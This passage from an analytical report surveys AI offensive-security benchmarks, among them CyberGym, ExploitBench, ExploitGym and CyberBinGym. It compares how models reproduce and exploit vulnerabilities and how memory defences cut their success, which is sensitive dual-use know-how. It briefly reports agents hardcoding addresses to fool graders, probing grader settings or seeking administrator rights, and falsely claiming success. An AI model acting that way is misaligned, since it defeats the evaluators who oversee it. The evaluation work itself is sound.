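A spending limit of $10 per task also cut Opus 4.6's score on the first stage from 66.3% to 39.7%. Shi and colleagues conclude from their earlier tests that finding the bug is the main obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.5 patched 82.3% of bugs when it had the PoC and crash log but completed only 19.2% of tasks from start to finish. More than half of those full runs hit the spending limit, and without the limit the rate was 34.1%. Budget therefore explains part of the gap, but the rest still supports their conclusion.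 They also report that the great majority of tasks that failed once failed again on a plain retry. Repeated failures like these make a thousand attempts less useful than they seem.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also withholds the description, and uses bugs that became known after CyberGym's. In each of 60 tasks, the agent gets the source code and a fuzz target, a small program that feeds a file's contents to the code under test, and has to produce a file that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led the ranking with 80.36%, but this score also covers 56 tasks in which the agent receives the PoC and writes a patch. Since patching from a PoC is the easier job in CyberGym-E2E, the combined score probably overstates how well the models find bugs.

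Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which makes some of the low scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, behind many smaller and cheaper models, and averaged only about four minutes per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36% in its ordinary form and 74.58% in a version listed as "CVP". Refusals may well explain much of both gaps. If so, the scores measure what users can get from these models rather than what the models are capable of.

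### From 11.9% to above 90%

In the first version of CyberGym, from June 2025, Wang and colleagues got their best score, 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. In the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, says the industry was shocked in April 2026 when Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. In June, Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reported that OpenAI's specialised model scored 85.6%.

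Some of this rise came from changes in how the models were run. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a list of published results, shows GPT-5 at 60.2% in a scaffold called SageAgent and 39.4% in OpenHands, even though the OpenHands run used the higher reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues got 22.0% from GPT-5, also in OpenHands with high reasoning, and the gap between the two OpenHands results is too large to be due to their smaller sample. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the number of steps allowed, must have had a large effect. With minimal reasoning, the same model had scored 7.7%.

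Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. In the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025), one of CyberGym's creators, gives a success rate of 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 "with increased trials". Wizwand lists 28.9% for a model in the Claude Sonnet 4 family. If both figures refer to the same model and to CyberGym, as seems likely, retries more than doubled its score.

Retries do not explain the 2026 results, however. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview one attempt at each of Wang and colleagues' 1,507 tasks, although an agent can submit several files within an attempt. Under the same conditions, Opus 4.5 scored 51% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. The three models' scores are the best evidence that the models themselves got much better at reproducing vulnerabilities.

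| Date | Model or system | Score | Set-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | OpenHands, extended reasoning off | Wang and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 version | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | OpenHands, extended reasoning off | Wang and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 version | GPT-5 | 22.0% | OpenHands, high reasoning, 300 tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 | 60.2% | SageAgent, medium reasoning | Wizwand |
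| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 83.1% | One attempt per task | depthfirst |
| May 2026 | Microsoft's MDASH system | 88.45% | System built around models | *CyberGym Benchmark* |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Reported by OpenAI | Machine Heart |
| Later in 2026 | Several companies' systems | Above 90% | Companies' own claims | depthfirst |

The best CyberGym scores have little room left to rise. depthfirst examined failures in its own research and found that some had little to do with the agent's ability. In some cases the description, the patch and the official PoC disagreed, and in others the test set-up interfered. depthfirst argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. The company sells security tools and has its own internal tests to promote, but the argument is sound, and CyberGym's creators have moved on to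 harder tests. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) lists CyberGym alongside CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym in a new public collection of results.

Wang and colleagues call CyberGym a "reliable proxy" for real-world capability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both at reproduction and in an open-ended search that found new vulnerabilities, but two models are too few to establish this. If reproduction scores are now bunched between 80% and 95%, they are of little use for predicting which model will be better at finding new bugs, even if the two abilities are closely related.

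### Whether models have seen the answers

All the bugs in CyberGym were public before the benchmark appeared, so a model's training data may include information about them, a problem known as contamination. Wang and colleagues checked for it by comparing each model's success rate on bugs disclosed before its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) with its rate on bugs disclosed later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier bugs and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-5 and o4-mini also did very slightly better on the later bugs. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

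With so few later bugs, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that memory didn't help. GPT-4.1 reproduced eight of the 142 bugs from after its cutoff. A rough 95% confidence interval for its drop runs from zero to about eight percentage points, so memory could account for none of its 9.7% success rate or most of it.

The comparison also can't be made for newer models. CyberGym's latest bug dates from April 2025, and Shi and colleagues give May 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5, so there are no later CyberGym bugs to test that model on, and presumably none for its successors. Wang and colleagues also argued against memorisation on the grounds that success rates were low everywhere, which made sense at 20% but doesn't at 85%.

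Shi and colleagues repeated the check with more recent bugs in CyberGym-E2E. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on bugs from before and after its cutoff (19.4% and 18.8%), while GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a drop that was again not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues instead renamed the functions and variables in 20 of their tasks, deleted the comments and moved the vulnerable files, so that a model could not recognise the code from these details. Their system's success rate at finding the vulnerabilities fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. The system could still have recognised the underlying logic, but it was evidently not relying on names.

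noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploitation, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model may have memorized the older vulnerabilities, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit.

Recalled answers probably account for only a small part of the rise in reproduction scores, given how little Opus 4.5 and the renamed code were affected. Training aimed at this kind of task is harder to rule out. OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, and a developer could train a model on thousands that are not in the benchmark. Such a model would do equally well on bugs from before and after its cutoff. It would be good at reproducing OSS-Fuzz bugs, but its score would be a weaker guide to its other security skills. Plain memorisation is simpler to counter. Testers can keep adding new bugs, as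 Shi and colleagues plan to do with CyberGym-E2E, and keep the agent offline, as Vals AI does, so that it can't look them up.

### Bugs that a fuzzer can find

A fuzzer found every bug in CyberGym, so each can be triggered by feeding a program a strange file. Nearly all are memory errors in C or C++ software. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such bugs may differ from those that people find by inspection. For example, an insurance company's website might let any customer read another customer's claims by changing a number in the page address. This flaw causes no memory error, so a sanitizer would not report it.

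The sanitizer helps the agent a great deal by immediately showing whether anything is wrong, which the agent can use to correct its next attempt. Someone looking for the flaw in the claims website, by contrast, has to work out what the program is supposed to allow before they can recognise a violation.

Other benchmarks use different oracles. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built CVE-Bench from 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, and the best agent they tested exploited up to 13% of them. In AgentXploit-Bench, a separate program checks whether the attack had its intended effect, such as giving access to a forbidden file. Both benchmarks are much smaller than CyberGym because somebody has to prepare a check for each vulnerability, whereas one sanitizer works for hundreds of projects.

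An attacker would choose a different set of memory errors from the one in CyberGym. By a count of the crash types that Wang and colleagues list, only about one bug in seven (218 of 1,507) shows up as an invalid write, like the stray colours in the image library. Most of the rest are invalid reads or uses of memory that the program never filled in, so a model could reproduce most of CyberGym without triggering a bug that overwrites anything. However, the crash type does not necessarily describe the underlying fault, and some invalid reads are valuable to an attacker because they leak secrets.

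Crashing a fuzz target does not show whether an outsider could trigger the bug in a finished product. depthfirst wants future tests to include this judgement and to count the false alarms an agent raises for each real bug. In one project, two of the five vulnerabilities reported by Liang and colleagues' system were false.

### What reproduction is good for

A maintainer who receives a bug report has to decide whether the bug is real and how urgent it is, which is called triage. Public reports often have no PoC, and experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from one, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. An agent that can do this for a few dollars saves the maintainer several hours of work. CyberGym gives agents a description of the vulnerability, which makes it a poor test of discovery but matches triage, where the maintainer has the same kind of description.

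Reproducing a vulnerability can also test whether its patch works. While testing agents, Wang and colleagues collected 759 files that still crashed the supposedly fixed programs. Most of the crashes came from other bugs, but some showed that the patch was incomplete, because the original fault could still be triggered in a slightly different way. They confirmed 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects. The benchmark's rule had counted these files as failures, so Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed versions with later ones in which the fault was gone.

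Patches that agents write also need checking. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of them only blocked the crash where the sanitizer had reported it, without fixing the underlying fault. A second PoC that reaches the fault by another route would expose such a patch. Once the fix is sound, the developers can keep the PoC as a regression test and rerun it after later changes to check that the bug has not returned.

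Attackers can use reproduction too. A patch reveals a good deal about the bug it fixes, and Level 3 of CyberGym puts the agent in the position of an attacker who studies a new patch to target users who have not installed it. The result is a file that crashes the program, which is all CyberGym scores. CyberBinGym also checks for an exploit.

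## Tests that ask for a working exploit from a known vulnerability

*CyberBinGym* measures the step from crashing a program to taking control of it most directly, because its agents attempt both on the same 100 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered the bug in 88% of the tasks and produced a working exploit in 20%. Claude Opus 5 triggered it in 85% and exploited it in 6%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, triggered it in 64% and produced no working exploits. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reproduced bugs at nearly the same rate, but GPT-5.6 exploited more than three times as many targets, a difference their crash scores don't show.

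### Two checks on the same program

Most reproduction tests supply source code. *CyberBinGym* takes its bugs from CyberGym and related OSS-Fuzz collections but withholds the source code and the bug description. The agent gets only compiled copies of the old and fixed programs, which are machine instructions without names or comments. This puts it in the position of an attacker studying an update to a commercial product. The median program has 2,794 functions, and the agent must find which ones the fix changed before it can work out why.

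The agent then submits a file that triggers the bug and a flag from a separate machine that runs the old version. A scorer checks the file on hidden copies of both versions, much as CyberGym does. The agent can reach the separate machine only by sending input to the program, and it has to make the program run commands to get the flag. People then read the record of each captured flag and reject any that the agent got by tampering with the test environment or by using a command feature the program already had.

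An exploit counts even if it uses a different bug from the one in the crash test, so GPT-5.6's 20% doesn't measure how often it turned the crashes in its 88% into exploits. In four of its successful attempts, GPT-5.6 rejected the patched bug as too weak and searched the old version for a better one.

All three agents crashed Apache Arrow, a library for handling data, in the same way, but only GPT-5.6 gained control. Opus 5 concluded that the bug only let it read memory, and it never got the flag. Kimi K3 found nothing useful to overwrite. GPT-5.6 rearranged its input file until the flaw overwrote a small stretch of memory, then followed what the program did with the damaged data and used that to gain control. Opus 5 did something similar on GnuPG, an encryption program, by turning a bug that the sanitizer had labelled an invalid read into a way of writing to memory. The label on a crash therefore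 doesn't reliably show what an attacker can do with the bug.

Some kinds of bug are easy to trigger but hard to exploit. GPT-5.6 reproduced all ten bugs in which a program wrongly releases memory, but exploited only one of them. It exploited eight of the 15 targets with invalid pointers (references to the wrong place in memory), but only four of the 40 with errors like the one in the image library, where a program runs past the end of its allotted memory. It triggered crashes less often in the most complex programs than in the simplest ones (85% against 95%), but exploited them more often (27.5% against 15%). *CyberBinGym* suggests that bigger programs may give an attacker more ways to exploit a bug once it has been triggered, though the groups are too small to establish this.

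### What the patched program adds

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 on 20 of the tasks with and without the fixed version of the program. With only the old version, GPT-5.6 triggered 55% of the bugs and exploited 10% of the targets. With both versions, it triggered 90% and exploited 25%, at a slightly lower cost. Having both versions lets the agent compare them to help locate the bug and check privately that its file crashes only the old one.

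The rise in exploits, from two tasks to five, could be luck. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks, it exploited an average of 11.7% of them per run and 25% in at least one of the three runs. The rise in crashes, from 11 tasks to 18, is firmer evidence, although the crash rate also varied between runs. The records of successful attempts are better evidence that patches help with exploitation. In 17 of the 26 successful attempts across all the agents, something in the patch led directly to the bug that the agent exploited.

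A written description of the vulnerability added little when the agent had both the vulnerable and patched versions. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 did slightly worse with a description than without one (86% against 90% for crashes, and 20% against 24% for exploits). Kimi K3 did slightly better with a description, and built its only exploit that way. In CyberGym, where the agent has no patch to study, the description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's score. A patch apparently provides much of the same information.

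### Sixteen steps inside Chrome's JavaScript engine

A pass-or-fail exploit test gives the same score to an agent that fell one step short and an agent that never started. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, which uses 41 V8 bugs, instead gives a mark for each of 16 steps. Five marks are for reaching the patched code and triggering the bug, four for capabilities inside the sandbox (the walled-off region of memory where V8 keeps a web page's objects), five for capabilities in the rest of the process's memory, and two for redirecting the program and running chosen code.

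Each agent gets the source code, a short description and the patch, and V8's normal defences stay on. The agent has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limit turns rather than hours or dollars because some companies' models respond more slowly or cost more for reasons unrelated to skill.

Language models sometimes claim to have succeeded when they haven't, or find a way to fool the scorer, so each mark above the crash tier requires a demonstration. To show that it can read memory, for example, the agent supplies code that must fetch a random number the grader has just hidden. The code must succeed in all three rounds, and the grader rearranges memory each time, so an address copied from an earlier run or a published write-up fails by the next round. The results travel through a private channel, so printing the right answer does not count. For the top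 mark, the agent's code must perform an action that code cannot request through JavaScript, using a random string that changes every round.

Agents did try things that these precautions were meant to stop. In 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with a fixed address written into them, none of which earned credit for it. They also found 19 cases in which an agent looked for the grader's settings or tried to get administrator rights. The drawback of such strict grading is that an exploit that works two times out of three scores nothing, but the strictness also makes a positive result unusually trustworthy.

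For each tier, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one step in any of three runs.

| Model | Ran the patched code | Triggered the bug | Power inside the sandbox | Power outside the sandbox | Ran chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
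| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was the only model to run its own code in these tests. Of the eight public models, Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 bugs but gained nothing from any of them, while four others often gained some power inside the sandbox but hardly ever got out. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer bugs than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 but gained power from more of them, so ranking the public models by crashes does not give their correct order at the next tier.

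More turns would probably not have helped the public models much. Lee and Brumley point out that the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, and that Mythos Preview typically ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. Different software around the model helped a little. GPT-5.5 completed an exploit for one bug when run in OpenAI's Codex, after getting only as far as redirecting the program without it.

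Press reports often credit Mythos Preview with 21 exploits instead of 18. Both numbers are correct, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, make clear. Lee and Brumley also ran a second version of the test, in which the software prompted models to submit their work, to wrap up near the limit or to carry on if they stopped early. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 bugs without these prompts and on 16 with them. Thirteen bugs appear in both counts, which leaves 21 different ones. The higher figure therefore gives the model six runs at each bug instead of three. (The 21 in the table is a different number that happens to match.)

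Newer models have gone further. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model ran its own code in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54%. That result can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 18, which is a count of bugs, not runs. But Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the bugs it could exploit, or very roughly 36 of 123 runs (29%) overall. On that estimate, the success rate per run nearly doubled within months. GPT-6 Astra's sharp drop on newer bugs is a reason to be cautious about any recent score on this set.

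### Hundreds of targets, with the crash supplied

ExploitGym covers much more software, with 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary applications and libraries, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues give the agent an input that triggers the bug, a description, the source code and the compiled program, but not the patch. The agent has two hours to turn the crash into unauthorised code execution and retrieve a flag. The bug has already been reproduced when the agent starts, so a failure can't be due to missing it.

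In the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences such as random memory layout. When they switched the defences back on, most of the exploits no longer worked. The AI companies also turned off the filters that normally block requests for exploits. With OpenAI's ordinary filters in place, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

| Model | Applications (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total with the intended bug | Flags won with another bug |
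|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The best model exploited the intended bug in 17% of the tasks, and most models managed less than 2%. Some of the low scores are poor measures of skill. Opus 4.7 often decided that the bug was not exploitable and stopped, so it spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The time limit also lowered Mythos Preview's score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 had found nearly all of its exploits within 30 minutes.

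These percentages are not comparable with those from ExploitBench. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of ExploitGym's V8 bugs with the defences off and 44% of ExploitBench's with them on, even though defences make exploitation harder. In ExploitBench, it had the patch, no time limit and three runs at each bug. The bugs also differ. Many of ExploitGym's came from fuzzers, and agents exploited these less often than bugs that people had reported.

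### When the agent uses a different bug

ExploitGym counts a captured flag as a success only if the AI judges decide that the agent used the bug it was given. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 58 attempts that two researchers had labelled independently. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on all 58, and one running Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, the Opus 4.6 judge wrongly accepted an exploit that used an unrelated bug.

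For most scores, both judges reviewed the exploits and people settled disagreements, but only the Opus 4.6 judge reviewed the runs that Anthropic carried out. In the trial, that judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits. If it made mistakes at the same rate on Mythos Preview's 226 flags, about five of the 157 exploits counted as successes were also unrelated, which would not change the ranking. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 in later ExploitGym runs, but the check in those runs was weaker because each model judged its own exploits.

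The benchmark's main measure counts a flag as a failure if the model won it with a bug other than the one it was told to use. Mythos Preview won 69 flags that way and GPT-5.5 won 90, all of which an attacker would consider successes. When every flag is counted, the two models are close, at 226 and 210, and most of Mythos Preview's lead disappears. Its advantage was mainly in exploiting the specified bug. That skill matters to a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous one reported bug is, but much less to an attacker who only wants to break into the system.

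When Wang and colleagues read the records, they found that the agent had usually come across a stronger flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. More rarely, it gave up on the supplied bug and searched the program afresh, in a few cases with a fuzzer. Wang and colleagues describe this as discovery, but it is weak evidence that the models can find zero-days. As in CyberGym-E2E, the targets are old versions with other bugs to find, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those bugs may not have been new to the agents.

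### Firefox 147

Anthropic's own Firefox test showed the most striking jump between two models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned bugs in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In 29 further attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of a register, a small store inside the processor, which is usually a late step towards running code of the attacker's choice.

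The conditions favoured the model. The target was the JavaScript engine in a test program that imitates part of the browser but lacks its layers of defence, including the sandbox that confines a web page's process. In the real browser, an attacker with a working exploit from this test would still be confined to the sandbox. Mozilla had fixed the bugs in Firefox 148. The agent started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, sorted into 50 groups, and Anthropic ran five trials on each group, 250 in total.

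Those 181 successes are successful attempts, and may involve far fewer than 181 bugs. Each trial starts from one group of crashes, but part of the task is to survey the available crashes and pick the most promising. A model that recognises a few easily exploited bugs could therefore succeed from many starting points. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview can reliably write exploits for this engine, which Opus 4.6 could not, but we can infer little from it about the share of Firefox bugs that either model can exploit.

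Later models have come close to the maximum score on this test. Anthropic reports scores of 221 out of 250 for Mythos 5 and 245 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 wrote 131 working exploits, a success rate of 52%. The same model exploited only 6% of the targets in *CyberBinGym*, where it was given compiled programs from 53 projects, no crashes to start from and one attempt at each target. A model's success rate at writing exploits therefore means very little without the test conditions.

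### From patch to exploit in hours

For an N-day, speed matters as much as the success rate, because the attacker has to act before people install the patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) timed Anthropic's models on patches for Firefox and Windows.

The Firefox part used 18 security patches for the JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model received the source code change and builds from before and after the fix, but not the test that Mozilla's developers had written for it. An exploit had to read a secret file on the old version and fail on the new one, which ties each success to the patched bug. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 bugs, the first in about 12 minutes. From those it built eight different exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced a crash for 11 bugs but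 exploited only two.

Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 bugs in the Windows kernel, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They gave the models the compiled programs from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public notice. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the bugs, all within six hours. It turned eight of these into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.8 crashed the system with 15 bugs and completed no exploits, though it assembled most of the pieces for one.

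| Patches | Model | Crashes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 for Firefox | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| 18 for Firefox | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 21 for Windows | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| 21 for Windows | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |

These times are shorter than the usual delay before users are protected. Mozilla's fixes appeared in its public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them, so an attacker watching the code could have had an exploit before any ordinary user had the patch. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that Xiao and colleagues consider fairly quick, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart on day 11.

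Past attacks were slower. The WannaCry worm spread across the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, and a 2020 Mandiant analysis found that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Those delays include time when nobody was working on an exploit, so they don't show how long the work takes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a skilled researcher needs days to weeks per bug, which is a better comparison with the hours Mythos Preview took.

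How much this helps an attacker depends on how quickly the victim patches. Suppose an exploit used to take two weeks to build and now takes half a day. An organisation that needs 43 days to install a patch, the median in Verizon's data, was exposed for 29 days and is now exposed for about 42. An organisation that patches within a week used to be safe and is now exposed for most of that week. Organisations that already patch promptly therefore lose the most protection when exploits are built faster. An attacker can also work on a whole month's patches at once, which would previously have taken a team of specialists.

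The experiment by Xiao and colleagues does not quite support their conclusion that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon with no special expertise. Specialists chose the patches, built the test machines and prepared the Windows files, which took about two hours of computing that the timings leave out. The published times are also the fastest of three trials for each bug. None of the exploits would get a stranger into a computer on its own. The Firefox ones attack the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and the Windows ones require an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also note that real attackers would have to find targets, deliver the exploit and escape detection. But the reported hours and dollars are low enough that many organisations would be exposed even if the true figures were ten times higher.

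### Bugs that nobody could exploit

An agent may score low partly because some bugs can't be exploited. Some can only crash a program, because the damaged memory holds nothing useful or the program stops before using it. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of ExploitGym. Most of its 898 bugs have no known exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Their runs, including the six-hour ones, exploited 239 different bugs in total, so the maximum is between 239 and 898. Mythos Preview's score of 157 is 66% of 239 and 17% of 898.

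In *CyberBinGym*, at least one agent exploited 22 of the 100 targets. Scoring agents on only those 22 makes the best ones look better than they are, because it leaves out every bug that no agent exploited. GPT-5.6 exploited 20 of the 22, but its own successes largely determined which targets were on that list. The 22 are more useful for judging the weaker agents. Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13 of them and Kimi K3 on 17, even though all 22 can be exploited, so at least part of the gap between crashing and exploiting is due to the agents.

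It is also hard to tell which bugs cannot be exploited. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 bug that tripped an internal check in the developers' version but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary one. Mythos Preview took full control using one of the Windows bugs, which Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". It caused crashes with 13 of the 14 low-rated bugs, but those crashes do not contradict Microsoft's ratings, which are about exploitation. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complicated. Experts are evidently too pessimistic about some bugs, so the share that can be exploited is probably higher than they would estimate, though still below 100%.

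One way to avoid this problem is to use only bugs that somebody has already exploited. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), all of which real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, so a score of 100% was possible. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts per contract, taking a simulated $35 million. No other model they tested did so. Smart contracts have little in common with browsers or kernels, so this result doesn't show the highest possible score on tests that use those. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks use bugs for which people have written working exploits, and on those tasks a model can't have failed because the bug was impossible to exploit.

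Unexploitable bugs do not bias comparisons between agents that attempt the same tasks, since no agent can exploit them. GPT-5.6 would still lead Opus 5 in *CyberBinGym* if half the targets turned out to be unexploitable. However, the share of exploitable bugs that each agent can exploit would change, and existing benchmarks can only give a range for that share.

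## Defences, exploit chains and reliability

An exploit for the image library may work on the researcher's own machine but only crash the insurance company's server. The exploit depends on where the program keeps things in memory, which varies with the version, the settings used to build it and what the program has been doing. The server may also have defences that her copy lacked. Carlini and colleagues warn that the Linux exploits they describe would probably break if someone rebuilt the kernel, the core of the operating system, with different settings.

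Kernel exploits are especially fragile. Wang and colleagues point out that every running program shares the kernel's memory, so unrelated activity can disturb the memory layout an exploit relies on. Many kernel bugs also appear only when two operations coincide, and the attacker can't fully control the timing.

### What each defence denies an attacker

Randomizing the memory layout hides the addresses an exploit needs. An attacker may still be able to overwrite memory, but she doesn't know what is there, so she usually needs a second bug that reveals an address. This is one reason attackers chain bugs together.

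A stack canary protects the record of where a program should resume after a function finishes. The program keeps this record in an area of memory called the stack, and an attacker who overwrites it can choose what the program does next. The canary is a secret value stored between the function's data and the record, so an overflow that runs from the data into the record also changes the canary. The program checks the value before it resumes and stops if it is wrong. The canary does not protect data elsewhere in memory, which an attacker can corrupt without changing the canary.

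The V8 heap sandbox limits the memory an attacker can reach by corrupting an object. Without it, a web page's objects contain full memory addresses, and an attacker who can alter an object can make it refer to anything in the process. With the sandbox on, V8 replaces those addresses with entry numbers in a separate table, so the attacker can still alter the page's objects but can't use them to reach the rest of the process's memory.

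A browser's process sandbox limits the damage if all of these defences fail. The browser handles each page in a process with very few permissions, so an attacker who runs code there still can't open the user's files or install a program. It is separate from V8's sandbox, which protects the memory of the process rather than the computer.

On the photograph server, a canary might turn a takeover into a crash, but an attacker could still use the crash to keep the service offline.

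### What happened when researchers switched them on

ExploitGym's main runs had the standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and gave each model another attempt at the tasks it had solved. Every target had random layout. Ordinary programs also had canaries, V8 had its heap sandbox, and the kernel had a restriction on a feature that lets unprivileged programs reach more kernel code.

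| Model | Applications | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| The other four models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 29% of the tasks it had solved with them off, and GPT-5.5 on 18%. The four weakest models repeated none of their successes. The defences also widened some gaps between models. On V8, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 with the defences off and by 17 to 3 with them on. A ranking made with the defences off can therefore hide a large difference in models' ability to attack real systems.

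GPT-5.4's V8 exploit from the previous section, which began with a bug that seemed harmless in the ordinary version, was among those that failed. Random layout kept the model from working out the addresses it needed, and sandboxing blocked its false objects. Even the V8 exploits that survived would not have taken over a computer through a real browser, because ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, runs V8 in a small stand-alone program without a browser's process sandbox.

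*CyberBinGym* rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding canaries, random layout and several other common protections. GPT-5.6 still triggered 15 of the bugs but exploited only two. Both exploits altered data that the added protections don't guard. One relied on memory addresses that appeared in the program's diagnostic messages, which an attacker on the internet might never see. The other needed repeated connections because the random layout meant each attempt depended on chance. In another program, the canary stopped an exploit that had worked before. The service also chose a new canary for every connection, so GPT-5.6 couldn't learn the value from failed attempts.

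### Why the reruns are a limited comparison

Rerunning only the solved tasks makes the defences look more effective than they are, because some of the original successes were lucky and might not be repeated even if nothing changed.

*CyberBinGym* has enough data for a rough estimate of how often a successful attempt would succeed again. GPT-5.6 ran three times on each of 20 tasks without the extra protections. Its average results imply seven successes on five tasks, with three tasks solved once, two solved twice and none solved all three times. A success picked at random from the seven had about a 29% chance of recurring in another run. At that rate, repeating the 20 successful attempts on the same unprotected programs would have produced about six exploits, compared with two on the hardened programs. By this reckoning, ordinary variation accounts for most of the fall from 20 to two, and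 the defences account for the fall from six to two. Seven successes are too few for a precise figure, but *CyberBinGym* also notes that variation in the agent's search and failures in delivering input to the service contributed to the drop.

ExploitGym has no repeat runs of this kind, so nobody can tell how much of Mythos Preview's fall from 157 to 45 was chance.

The 45 is also probably lower than the number of ExploitGym tasks that Mythos Preview could solve with the defences on. The 741 tasks it had failed without defences were never rerun with them on. It had failed some of those only by bad luck or by running out of time, and a fresh attempt might have succeeded even against the defences. So the reruns probably exaggerate the share of exploits that defences stop. A fairer test would run every task several times under both conditions. ExploitBench makes three attempts at every bug with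 V8's defences on, but it has no runs without them to compare.

### The chains Anthropic reported in April 2026

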